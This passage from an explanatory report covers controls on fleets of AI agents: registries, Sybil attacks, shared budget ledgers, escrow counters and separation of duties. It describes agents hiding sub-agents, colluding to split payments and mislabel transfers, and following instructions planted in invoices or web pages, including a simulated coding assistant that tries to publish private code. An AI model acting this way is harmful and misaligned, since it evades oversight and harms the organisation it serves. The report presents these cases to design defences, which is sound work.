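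Detection finds some agents nobody declared. AWS can detect agents across a customer's connected accounts, according to AWS's *ICYMI* (2026), but only those on AgentCore Runtime, its own service for running agents. An agent on an employee's laptop or with another cloud provider would not appear. Detection can also show that a program is running without showing who it works for.

The strictest method is to refuse credentials to any agent without a record. An unregistered agent could still produce text, but it could not log in to pay a supplier or change a live system. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* shows that a platform can require agents to be registered to run. It warned that agents registered only through an old interface would stop functioning unless customers registered them again by 15 June 2026. The notice also shows a drawback of this method, which is that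 useful work can stop because someone overlooked a form.

Refusing access to unregistered agents fails if they can borrow credentials. An employee may give an agent their own password, or 1,000 copies may share a key issued to one. To prevent sharing, the organisation can give each copy its own credential that works only for that copy and expires within minutes. An agent working in an employee's logged-in browser will still look like the employee.

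An organisation should therefore refuse credentials to unregistered agents wherever those agents could do serious harm. Declarations can supply the details that software cannot observe, and detection can check for agents that are running unregistered anyway.

### Agents that start agents, and agents that last for seconds

An agent may start other agents by calling copies of its own model or setting up a different model. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no way to determine when an agent had done this. If the organisation refuses credentials to unregistered agents, a hidden sub-agent has to pass its work back to its parent, and the ledger counts any action that follows against the parent.

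For registered sub-agents, the parent field prevents allowances from multiplying. If every child's allowance comes out of its parent's, the family of 11,111 agents in the earlier example has $100 in total instead of about $1.1 million. Similarly, a child should have only permissions that its parent has, and its record should expire no later than its parent's.

People can't approve each record when agents are very short-lived. If 10,000 instances are running at any moment and each lasts 30 seconds, about 333 start every second, or 28.8 million a day. A manager can instead approve a template that fixes the model, principal, authority and maximum number of copies. The system that issues credentials then adds a record automatically whenever it starts an instance from that template.

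Periodic scans are not enough for such a fleet. A scan every five minutes would correctly count 10,000 instances each time, but it would miss nine out of ten agents because they would start and finish between scans. The organisation could use those counts to enforce a cap on concurrent instances, but it could not charge each payment to the agent that made it.

Some agents also crash without reporting that they have finished, so records should expire unless the agent renews them. The expiry time has to be short. If every record lasts 60 seconds and no agent closes its record after its 30 seconds of work, the register will show 20,000 instances when only 10,000 are running. That error cannot push the fleet over its cap, but it leaves half the allowance unused.

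### One party posing as many

A cap per customer or per agent relies on different identities belonging to different parties. In a *Sybil attack*, one party pretends to be many different parties. If each account may spend $500 a day, someone with 200 accounts can spend $100,000 a day, and the register will list 200 customers, each within the limit.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that it is practically impossible to prevent one participant from posing as many without a trusted central authority. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work and know each other only through the messages they exchange. Without an authority to identify newcomers, a computer can either test them itself or rely on other members to vouch for them, and Douceur proved that both methods have severe limits.

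A test might require each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve, so a participant with ρ times as much computing power can pass under ρ different names. If a scheme admits anyone with a single chip, a company with 100,000 chips can pose as 100,000 parties. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or one machine can keep passing it under new names without limit.

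Vouching can fail even more badly. If a newcomer needs *q* existing members to vouch for it, *q* dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like. If honest members run their tests at different times, even a single weak machine can present a different name to each group of *q* members. It then gets about one identity for every *q* honest members, or 100 identities if there are 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10.

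Douceur concluded that a large network could not realistically meet the conditions for avoiding Sybil attacks, such as nearly equal resources and simultaneous tests. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate them, but notes that Douceur gives no method for making sure each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check manually or in person, which is costly at scale.

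The result is a problem for designs such as the *Agent Identity Protocol*, another Internet-Draft, which avoids central identity providers. Signatures can prove that two requests were signed with the same key, but not that two keys belong to different parties. The April version of Drake's draft allowed several registry operators, but the October version requires a single operator, because otherwise one chip could obtain an identity from each registry.

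Tying identities to hardware makes them more expensive but does not limit their number. Suppose a security token costs $50 and each identity may spend $500 a day. An attacker could buy 200 tokens for $10,000 and then spend up to $100,000 a day.

Douceur's result is less of an obstacle for a company's own agents, because the company issues the credentials and can act as the trusted authority. A developer's cap on a model family does not depend on identities if the instances run on hardware the developer controls, since usage from all 200 accounts counts toward the same total. Caps per customer are harder, because someone has to verify who owns each account and trace subsidiaries to their parent company. Chan and colleagues point to a similar practice at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine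 their data across accounts and brokers.

### Estimating how many agents the register misses

An organisation can estimate the number of unregistered agents by comparing the register with a second list, such as the agents visible in its network logs. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of an animal population when they cannot catch every animal.

Suppose the register lists 900 agents, the logs show 600, and 500 appear in both. The two lists together contain 900 + 600 − 500 = 1,000 different agents. Of the 600 agents in the logs, 500 are in the register, so the register seems to include five sixths of all agents. The estimated total is therefore

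900 × 600 ÷ 500 = 1,080.

That leaves about 80 agents on neither list, in addition to the 100 that appear in the logs but not in the register. With lists of this size, random variation alone would give the estimate of 80 a 95 percent range of roughly 54 to 106.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that registered and unregistered agents are equally likely to appear in the logs. This is doubtful, because a team that registers its agents probably also sends their traffic through the company network, while a team that skips registration may use a private connection. Among registered agents, 500 appear in the logs and 400 do not, a ratio of 5 to 4. The estimate of 80 agents on neither list applies the same ratio to the 100 unregistered agents in the logs. If the ratio for unregistered agents were only a fifth as high, or 1 to 4, there would be 400 agents on neither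 list.

Missed matches between the lists, by contrast, raise the estimate. If 50 of the 500 matches are missed because the lists use different names for the same agent, the estimated total rises to 1,200. Both lists must also cover the same period, especially if agents run for only seconds.

The organisation can use the result to estimate *u*, the uncounted use it subtracts when setting a cap. If unregistered agents can each spend up to $100 a day, 80 of them add $8,000 a day to *u*, and 400 add $40,000. The 100 that appear only in the logs add another $10,000 a day until someone registers or stops them. The method works better for agents left unregistered through carelessness, because none of these figures covers an agent whose operator deliberately keeps it off both lists.

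### What a register reveals about people

A register of agents also contains information about the people they work for. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over much of what people do, records of the agents' activity may amount to records of their users' lives. An agent's log might show that its user consulted a divorce lawyer or applied for another job. Governments and companies could abuse these records, and they could watch agents more easily than people because so much of the agents' activity passes through a few companies. If important services accept only certified agents, users may also have to choose a provider that logs far more than they would like.

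Chan and colleagues suggest collecting information in proportion to the risk. Rules could focus on businesses and on dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and leave most personal use alone. The public might see only totals, while investigators would need a compelling reason, and perhaps an independent adjudicator's approval, to see a named person's records. Real-time monitoring can also enforce some rules without keeping a record of what the agent did.

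Drake proposes leaving the operator out of the central record, but then a ledger could not attribute usage to anyone. A compromise is to give each principal a code. The ledger needs that code, the model, the amount and the time, but not the principal's name or the content of the task. A separate body could hold the names and release them only for an investigation. It would have to verify each principal once so that one person could not collect many codes.

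A register could identify only the largest users, as the futures regulator does. This protects everyone else's privacy but gives large users a reason to split their activity among many small accounts. The privacy objection is weaker for a register of a company's own agents, because they act for the company and use its money. The records may still show what individual employees asked their agents to do, so the company should restrict who can read them.

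## Enforcing a shared budget while the agents run

A register shows an organisation whose account to charge for an action, but a charge recorded after the action can't stop that action from exceeding the cap. An organisation that adds up its agents' payments once an hour may discover that they passed the limit 50 minutes earlier. The ledger therefore has to check each action against the cap before the agent takes it, counting actions that other agents have started but not finished.

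### How agents overrun their budgets

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up costs their users had not intended. The incidents come from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for building or running agents. Developers sometimes fixed a fault on the day someone reported it, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it.

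The most severe incident in the catalogue cost one user about $2,150. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a more expensive one from late 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system got stuck in a loop of asking for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days before anyone noticed.

Khan's catalogue has 110 entries, including 47 related entries such as requests for a spending cap that a project lacked. Khan sorted all 110 by cause. In the largest group, with 27 entries, agents kept repeating a failing step. In 22, the software didn't show costs properly. In 12, it had no adequate spending cap, and in 11, the trouble arose when one agent passed work to several others. Two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately, so these counts are rough. The catalogue shows that overruns recur across many projects, but not how common they are, since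 Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported cost problems.

The last group includes a fault that a limit on the total alone does not prevent. Khan reproduced it with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units. Each agent checked the balance, made a model call that cost 23 units, and recorded the cost when the answer came back. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so each found 60 units available, and together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 runs.

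Khan then made each agent reserve an estimated 31 units before its call, with a lock that let only one agent at a time change the balance. The total never exceeded 60, but the fix blocked some useful work. Two calls would have used only 46 units, but two reservations came to 62, so only one of the three agents could make its call. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so the experiment explains the fault but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

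In another test, an agent kept retrying a task, and five existing tools let it exceed its budget in every run. Some limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and the others recorded the cost only after each call. Khan's software estimated the cost before each call and refused any call that would exceed the remaining budget, and the agent never overspent. On tasks with a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimate did equally well, so the timing of the check matters more than the choice of software.

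### Reserve, act, then confirm or release

*The Irreversibility Budget*, by Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, describes a ledger that makes reservations of this kind for actions in the outside world. Its running example is a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure to unrecoverable losses over a trading day. An alert about a supplier's rising prices could lead all 50 agents to buy at once, each within its own limit.

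The agents act through a *runtime*, which is trusted software that they cannot change. For each action, the runtime goes through five steps:

1. It prices the action by the loss that would remain after refunds, cancellations and any other recovery.
2. It adds this charge to the amounts already reserved and committed in three ledgers, which belong to the agent, the workflow the agent is part of, and the organisation. If any of the three would go over its budget, the runtime refuses the action.
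3. If all three have room, it reserves the charge in each of them.
4. It lets the action go ahead.
5. If the action succeeds, it confirms the charge, which then counts as committed. If the agent cancels the action or the company successfully reverses it, the runtime releases the charge.

In symbols, an action with charge *c* may go ahead only if every ledger *ℓ* on the path from agent to organisation satisfies

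reserved(ℓ) + committed(ℓ) + c ≤ B(ℓ),

where *B(ℓ)* is that ledger's budget. The runtime has to carry out the second and third steps as one operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise two agents could both pass the check before either had reserved anything, as in Khan's experiment.

Nobody knows in advance how much of an order's value the company could recover, so the charge has to allow for a bad outcome. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charge at the 95th percentile of the loss. In their example, the company recovers 75 percent of an order's value on average, but in the worst 5 percent of cases it loses at least 52 percent. The runtime therefore charges $10,400 for a $20,000 order, although the average loss on that order would be $5,000.

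Suppose an agent proposes that order when the company's ledger shows $180,000 committed and $62,000 reserved. The new total would be $252,400, so the runtime refuses, even if the agent and its workflow have plenty of budget left. If another agent then cancels a pending order with the same charge, the company's total falls to $231,600. The first agent can then retry its order, which would bring the total back to $242,000.

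A person with the right authority can still approve an action that doesn't fit within the budget. The runtime charges the action to a separate, audited allowance and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. This keeps a record of every risk that someone knowingly accepted. The number of such approvals has its own limit.

### Why the agent must not set the price

If an agent could decide how much of its budget each action used, it could describe a nonrefundable payment as refundable and use almost none of the budget. It might do so by mistake, or because an attacker had planted instructions in a web page it read. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, the runtime works out the type of each action from the tool the agent called, the address the request went to, the form of the request and, later, the receipt. If the runtime can't identify an action, it deducts the largest amount set for any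 type that matches.

An agent can't get around the budget by splitting an order either. Two $10,000 orders use as much of the budget as one $20,000 order, whereas a $50,000 limit per order lets an agent spend any amount in small enough orders.

This works only if the agent has no other way to act. If it holds the company's card number, it can pay a supplier directly, and the ledger won't record the payment. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, therefore send every protected action through a gateway that refuses requests without a valid reservation. In practice, the gateway, not the agent, should hold the card number. The organisation still has to trust the people who write the price list and run the gateway.

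### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the purchasing fleet over 1,000 time steps. Each agent had a 0.05 percent chance of proposing an order at each step in calm periods and a 5 percent chance during a price alert lasting 50 steps. On average, this produces about 24 orders in the calm periods and 125 during the alert. The median order was about $15,000. They ran the simulation 300 times with the shared ledger and 300 times with local limits, which were the $50,000 maximum per order and a limit on how often each agent could buy.

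Every order passed the local limits, yet the fleet exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs. The average unrecoverable loss was $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared ledger, no run exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss was about $120,000. This was roughly half the tolerance because the ledger reserved 52 percent of each order's value, while the average loss was 25 percent.

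The company's loss tolerance was $250,000 at every fleet size. Under local limits, the loss grew with the fleet. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but 200 agents lost 9.7 times that amount and 1,000 lost 48 times that amount, or $12 million. With the ledger, the loss stayed near $120,000 at every fleet size.

Stopping the fleet once losses reached the tolerance worked less well. With instant information, the loss was 1.03 times the tolerance because the last order had already gone out. With information 50 steps old, a delay as long as the whole alert, the loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as with no shared limit.

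Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated a group of agents that colluded to move $1.5 million in small pieces. The local limits let through the entire sum. The ledger let through $459,000, which fell to $200,000 with an added rule that no single principal could use more than 5 percent of the budget.

### Where the ledger failed

These results assume correct prices. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler used incorrect prices, or set the budget above the tolerance, the ledger often let the fleet lose too much.

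| What went wrong | Runs in which the loss exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| The ledger charged half the correct price | 32% |
| Colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The alert also reduced average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with higher prices from five steps after the alert began | 39% |
| The company set the budget at twice its tolerance | up to 33% |

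The problem in the third row is the hardest to fix. The ledger adds up charges as if each order's outcome were independent of the others. But the event that makes all the agents buy may also make their orders harder to reverse, for example if a supplier will accept one cancellation but not 50. When average recovery falls to 25 percent, the company loses 75 percent of an order's value while the ledger charges 52 percent. If such orders used up the whole $250,000 budget, the expected loss would be about $360,000, and the ledger would still show the company within its limit. Raising prices during the alert helps only if it happens almost at once, and it did not help after a delay of ten steps.

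Charging actions too much against the budget is safer than charging too little, but it blocks useful work. At four times the correct rate, the agents could carry out only 5 percent of their proposed actions, measured by value. Setting a separate rate for each type of action reduces this loss. On a mixture of refundable and final transactions, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the transactions' face value.

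Even with correct prices, the ledger refused many legitimate orders. It allowed all routine orders before the alert but only 14 percent of them during the alert. Afterwards the budget was nearly exhausted, so routine buying had to wait for the next period. When a supervisor could approve up to 50 actions per period, 93 percent of later orders went ahead, but exposure rose by $75,000. Separate budgets for each workflow also helped. When one workflow misbehaved, the others completed 48 percent of their work with a single shared ledger and 89 percent when the misbehaving workflow was limited to 60 percent of the shared budget.

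An attacker can exploit budget refills by spreading a campaign across several periods. In a test with three budget periods, agents that did this got 72 percent of the campaign through. A single ledger covering all three periods, with a budget of 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped work altogether or made no difference.

The failures with correlated losses matter only if real agents tend to act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, agents that received the same task took the same external actions far more often than chance would produce, as expected. The AgentDojo result is more informative because the agents had different tasks. When they came across the same malicious instruction, on average 84 percent of them took the same external action. For the instruction with the weakest effect,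 the figure was 48 percent.

Those agents ran separately in tests, not together in a company. Their records show that a shared instruction can make many agents act alike, but they don't measure how much money such a group would lose or recover. The ledger has run only in simulation, with prices that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler constructed. The simulation left out refunds and parts of the cycle of reserving, confirming and releasing.

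### Dividing a budget among agents

Often one agent receives a budget and passes parts of it to others. Ye and Tan give the rule that keeps this safe, which they call a conservation law. For each resource *r*, such as tokens or dollars, the use of all agents together must not exceed the system's budget:

Σ_j c_j(r) ≤ B(r).

Here *c_j(r)* is what agent *j* has used. The budgets an agent hands out must total no more than its own, as with the allowances of registered sub-agents.

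Ye and Tan describe three ways to choose the shares, all of which first set aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent, for coordination and unexpected costs. The organisation can divide the rest in proportion to how hard it estimates each task to be, or equally among the agents if it can't estimate this. Alternatively, the agents can request amounts and a coordinator can decide how much each one gets, up to a maximum.

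If 10 percent of a 100,000-token budget is held in reserve, 90,000 tokens remain to be divided. Split in proportion to estimated difficulty, three tasks rated 3, 2 and 1 would get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens, while equal shares would be 30,000 each. When an agent finishes, its unused tokens return to a common pool. If the first agent used only 25,000 of its 45,000 tokens, the pool would contain the remaining 20,000 and the 10,000 in reserve, and an agent that ran short could draw on both.

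Ye and Tan report no violation of the conservation law in 50 trials with a team of three agents, meaning that the budgets the agents received never added up to more than the total. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The monitor could count tokens only after a call to the model had finished, so it could prevent the next call but not the one that broke the limit. If all three agents had overshot by the same proportion, the team would have exceeded its total budget even though the budgets assigned to the agents did not.

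Reserving the most that a call could cost closes this gap, if that maximum can be calculated. The usual method is to estimate the tokens in the request and add the maximum length of the answer. Khan's default estimate reserved about six times the actual cost on average, which left less money available to other agents. Counting the tokens exactly before each call reduced the reservation to about the actual cost, but delayed each call by one to two seconds. Even a cautious estimate can be too low for models that reason at length before they answer, because a limit on the length of the answer may not cover the hidden reasoning, which the provider also charges for.

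Budgets also change how much the agents use. On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan found that average use fell by 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, when agents had a token budget and regular updates on how much was left. The success rate fell from 60 to 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents with budgets also got only half as many attempts, so the budget alone may not explain the drop in token use.

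### When nobody knows whether an action succeeded

Agents can overspend despite the cycle of reserving and confirming if a reply goes missing. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a user allows two payments and a coordinator allocates one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives. After a while the coordinator concludes that A has failed and reallocates A's payment to B, which spends it. Then A's payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments, although the coordinator's allocations never totalled more than two.

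Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money charged for as long as the outcome is uncertain. The ledger sorts everything it has ever issued into six categories, which must always add up to the original amount:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money *in transit* is on its way from one agent to another. Money in *quarantine* belongs to an action that the agent has sent but whose result is still unknown. The money moves to *committed* if a trustworthy receipt shows that the action succeeded, and back to *available* only if the gateway can prove that the action did not happen and can no longer happen. If neither proof ever arrives, the ledger writes the money off as *forfeited*. Each action carries a unique key so that the gateway can recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

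This conflicts with Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's suggestion to let old reservations expire when the budget runs low. Expiry is safe if the agent never sent the action, but if the agent has already sent it, expiry can lead to the third payment in the example.

Because of this caution, a broken connection can use up the budget without a single confirmed purchase. If a supplier's system stops replying after 20 orders of $10,400 each, the ledger has to hold back $208,000 until someone finds out what happened. An attacker could cause the same blockage on purpose.

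Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the budget if every action passes through the gateway and the gateway's receipts are reliable. They also checked small versions of it by computer and deliberately crashed a two-process test system. They have not run it in production.

### Counting across many machines

A large fleet runs on many machines, often in several data centres, so enforcing a shared budget requires tracking what all of them spend. A single central counter is the most accurate way to do this, because it must approve each action before a machine takes it. The counting itself is fast. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's test ledger took 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge across its three levels, but it kept everything in one computer's memory. A ledger in real use would take longer, because it has to save each charge permanently and wait for messages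 to cross the network. If a data centre loses contact with the counter, its agents must either stop or spend money that the counter doesn't record.

Many systems avoid the wait by letting each machine work from a recent copy of the total. The overshoot can then be as large as the rate of spending multiplied by the age of the copy. If a fleet spends $10,000 a minute and the count is 30 seconds old, it can overspend by

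$10,000 × 0.5 = $5,000.

An organisation with a $250,000 budget could allow for this by stopping its agents at $245,000. But the formula has to use the fleet's highest possible spending rate, not its ordinary rate. During the simulated price alert, orders became 100 times as frequent. If a fleet's spending rose from $10,000 to $1 million a minute, it would spend $500,000 in those 30 seconds, twice the budget.

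Fixed shares need no communication. If no machine exceeds its share, the total stays within budget even when the count is hours old. But as with equal limits for agents, one machine can run out while others have money left. Shares can also be too small to use. When Khan split his 60 units equally among three agents, each had 20 but needed to reserve 31, so none could do anything. Dividing $250,000 among 50 purchasing agents would have the same effect, because each would have $5,000 and the median order of $15,000 carries a charge of $7,800.

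*Escrow* combines the safety of fixed shares with the ability to reallocate the budget. It comes from O'Neil's 1986 database paper, *The Escrow Transactional Method*. At the time, databases typically locked a record while one user changed it, so a slow order for ten items could prevent everyone else from ordering the same product. O'Neil proposed setting aside only the ten items, which the order would later use or return, so that other customers could buy the rest in the meantime. To decide whether a new order fits, the database assumes that every outstanding order will go through.

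O'Neil compares this to a company doing a deal across several continents over unreliable communication lines. The company would move the necessary sum into an escrow account and carry on with its other business, rather than freeze its whole bank account until the deal closed.

In O'Neil's method the database sets aside an amount for each transaction. Later researchers gave each site a standing allotment that it can spend without asking anyone. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes a counter of this kind, the Bounded Counter. A site's remaining allotment is

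what it started with or added + what others transferred to it − what it transferred to others − what it has spent.

If an action would use more than a site's share of the budget, the site must refuse it or obtain more from elsewhere. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) explains that the total stays within the budget because the shares together never exceed the value of the counter. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies the same method to a health system's budget, where a site has to contact the others only when its own share is too small.

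The purchasing company could split its $250,000 into five allotments of $40,000 and a reserve of $50,000. Suppose site A has spent $38,000 and needs to place an order that costs $10,400.

| Moment | Site A has left | The other four sites have left | Reserve | Spent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | $40,000 | $160,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| A has spent $38,000 | $2,000 | $160,000 | $50,000 | $38,000 | $250,000 |
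| The reserve transfers $10,000 to A | $12,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $38,000 | $250,000 |
| A places the order | $1,600 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $48,400 | $250,000 |

Site A has to communicate only once, when its allotment runs short. The reserve must subtract the $10,000 before A adds it. If the message gets lost, neither has the money for a while, which may delay an order but can't break the cap. The allotments are also large enough to be useful, since the largest order an agent may place, $50,000, carries a charge of $26,000.

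If site A loses its connection at the start of the day, it can still spend its $40,000, and the other sites can use the remaining $210,000. Nobody may give A's allotment to another site in the meantime, because A might be spending it and the total could then reach $290,000. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this restriction. If two sites can't communicate, an unassigned dollar can't be available to both without the risk that both spend it. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance how much each site may spend while disconnected.

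How much of the budget to allot to the sites and how much to hold in reserve depends on how often connections fail and how uneven the demand is. Large allotments keep the sites working through an outage but leave more money idle at sites that don't need it, while a large reserve can go wherever demand is highest but only if the network is working. An organisation could also keep the most dangerous actions, such as deleting production data, on the central counter and use allotments for ordinary purchases.

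### What commercial spending limits do

Companies that use AI models through a provider can already limit their total spending. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Spend limits*, a *spend alert* sends a notification when monthly spending reaches a chosen amount, but the agents can continue. A *hard limit* makes OpenAI's system reject further requests with an error until someone raises or removes the limit or the next month begins. A customer can set a hard limit for the whole organisation and another for each project, and both then apply to the project's requests.

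The difference between an alert and a hard limit matters most when nobody is watching. Suppose a company has a budget of $250,000 with an alert at $200,000, and its agents are spending $10,000 a minute when the alert goes out at 2 a.m. They will pass the budget five minutes later. If nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m., the agents will have spent $3.8 million by then. A hard limit would have stopped them close to $250,000.

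OpenAI warns that enforcement of its spending limits is not instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed them. It gives no figure for the delay, so a customer can't calculate the overshoot in advance.

A team can easily mistake a spending alert for a cap. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* shows how to manage these settings from configuration files. Its main example limits how fast a project may use one model and sets an alert for monthly spending. The guide says that the alert does not stop requests, so a team that copies the example has no hard limit on monthly spending.

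Providers can also change what a limit does. In the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a user reported that project limits now only triggered notifications, and that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed this and said the documentation was wrong. The current guide describes hard limits again. A customer who relies on a hard limit can test it by setting it very low on a test project and checking that requests fail.

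Cloudflare offers a similar control in its AI Gateway, which passes requests from a company's software to models from several providers. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that the gateway blocks requests once spending in a fixed or rolling period reaches the limit. A customer can give each agent its own budget, or set an aggregate cap by having all agents and providers share one. The customer can do both, since the gateway applies every rule that covers a request.

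The gateway checks the balance before each request but records the cost after the request finishes. Many simultaneous requests can therefore exceed the limit, for the same reason that Khan's three agents did. Cloudflare acknowledges this and adds that the costs it records are estimates. A limit on this gateway needs a margin for the most requests that could run at once. If 5,000 requests costing $2 each are in progress when the total reaches the limit, the company will spend up to $10,000 over the limit.

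A customer can also have Cloudflare switch to a cheaper model when the budget for the first one runs out. This keeps the service available to its users, but the agents also keep working and spending. Unless a second limit covers both models, the customer has capped spending on the first model but not total spending.

Both companies' limits count only what a customer pays to use the models, not the orders that the customer's agents place with suppliers. To cap those orders, the customer needs a ledger at the point where its agents' payments go out.

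## Dividing duties so that no one model controls every step

A shared budget limits how much a fleet spends, but the fleet can stay within it and still make bad payments. If an agent pays a forged $9,000 invoice, the ledger records an ordinary charge, and the total may still be far below the cap. Companies guard against bad payments through *separation of duties*. One employee proposes paying an invoice, another approves it, a third sends the money, and an auditor checks the records later.

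### Fixed rules and rules for each session

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, includes a version of this rule among its design principles for secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Saltzer and Schroeder write, in a passage Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open the lock.

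David Clark and David Wilson applied the accountants' version of the rule to computers in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, so business systems should split a transaction into parts and have a different person carry out each one. They accepted that the rule fails if those people collude.

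Under a *fixed* rule, an employee who may propose payments never has permission to approve any. Software can check this when it assigns permissions, but no payments can be made if an office's only approver is ill. A *dynamic* rule lets an employee have both permissions but not use both in the same session, or on the same invoice. Ana can approve Ben's invoice in the morning and propose her own in the afternoon, as long as someone else approves hers. Nash and Poland described a dynamic rule that businesses used but that mechanisms built to the US Defense Department's security criteria could not enforce on their own.

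*ContextNest* (2026) applies a dynamic rule to the documents that AI agents may rely on. Whoever wrote a version of a document may not publish that version, even if they are a reviewer. The server enforces this, so a faulty or malicious program on the user's side can't skip the check.

A rule that covers only one session is too weak for agents, because an agent could propose an invoice, end its session and approve the invoice in a new one. Applying the rule to each invoice across sessions prevents this only if copies of a model count as one party. If the software compares only instance names, instance 17 can approve what instance 16 proposed, even though both run on the same weights. The software should therefore look up both agents' models in the register and reject the approval if the models belong to the same family.

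### Combinations of authority that no agent may hold

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a way to keep dangerous permissions apart as agents move between tasks. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. In this design, each agent has a *baseline*, the few permissions it always holds, and an *envelope*, the most it can get without a policy change. The agent's owner sets the envelope. The organisation's security staff set a *ceiling*, which rules out certain combinations of authority.

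An invoice agent's baseline might let it read incoming invoices, while its envelope also covers confidential account records and payments. When a task needs more than the baseline, the agent requests the extra permission from the *issuer*, the trusted software that hands out credentials. The issuer grants it for a limited time.

To apply the ceiling, the organisation labels each permission with the properties that make it risky. Parkinson and colleagues use three: contact with untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a channel through which the agent can send something out or change something. An agent may have any two but never all three. Otherwise an attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent read confidential records and send them away. If *P* is a forbidden set of properties, *Π* the set that the session has already acquired and *x* the properties of the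 permission requested, the issuer refuses the request when

P ⊆ Π ∪ x.

An organisation could write the separation of duties for invoices in the same form, by labelling proposing, approving, paying and auditing as properties and forbidding any combination of two.

The properties stay with the session even after the agent gives a permission back, because what the agent read may still be in its context. An ordinary dynamic rule covers only the permissions in use at the same time. Under this stricter rule, an agent that has read a supplier's invoice and the confidential account records can't make the payment, even if it no longer has access to the records. The company has to approve an exception or pass the job to a separate session through a trusted step that removes everything dangerous, for example by passing on only the supplier's number and the amount.

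Sub-agents inherit their parent's properties. Without this rule, an agent that had read the confidential records could start a sub-agent with a clean history, tell it what the records contained and have it send that information out. An agent also can't clear its own history by requesting a new session, because the issuer creates a session only when the owner starts a task.

Sub-agents also share their parent's budget, which limits how much extra authority they may hold and for how long. In the paper's example, permission to read costs 1 unit a minute, permission to write costs 3 and permission to administer costs 9. The issuer multiplies the cost by 1 ÷ (1 − φ), where *φ* is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of three properties the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. A budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute allows at most

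600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units

in an hour, unless the owner approves more. That is no more than 300 minutes of write access, whether one agent holds it or 100 sub-agents divide it among themselves. The budget is thus an aggregate cap on authority, though it covers only one owner's agents.

Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the design on real agents. They ran a short simulation of a coding assistant, with numbers they chose for illustration. The assistant read a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It gained access to eight private repositories, one a minute, but the ceiling blocked its attempt to publish. When the budget ran out, it lost access to all eight, after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes. It tried to publish again 15 minutes later, and the ceiling blocked it again because the session still counted as having seen sensitive data. The ceiling prevented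 the leak, while the budget only limited how much code the assistant could read.

This outcome follows from the rules, provided the labels are right and every credential comes from the issuer. If someone labelled a tool as having no outside channel when it had one, the ceiling would not stop the code from getting out. Parkinson and colleagues also want agents to see how much each permission counts against the ceiling, so that they choose less powerful ones, but whether they would is an open question.

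Even a ceiling that works perfectly divides only authority. The same model could still propose, approve and send a payment in separate sessions, and make the same mistake in each.

### Why two copies do not count as two people

Separation of duties works because the approver may notice what the proposer missed. Suppose each of two agents misses a share *p* of forged invoices, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the agents always miss the same invoices. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the standard formula for the chance that both miss one:

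P(both miss) = p² + r · p(1 − p).

If each agent misses 5 percent and their misses are independent, the chance is 0.05² = 0.25 percent. With a correlation of 0.6 it is

0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031, or 3.1 percent.

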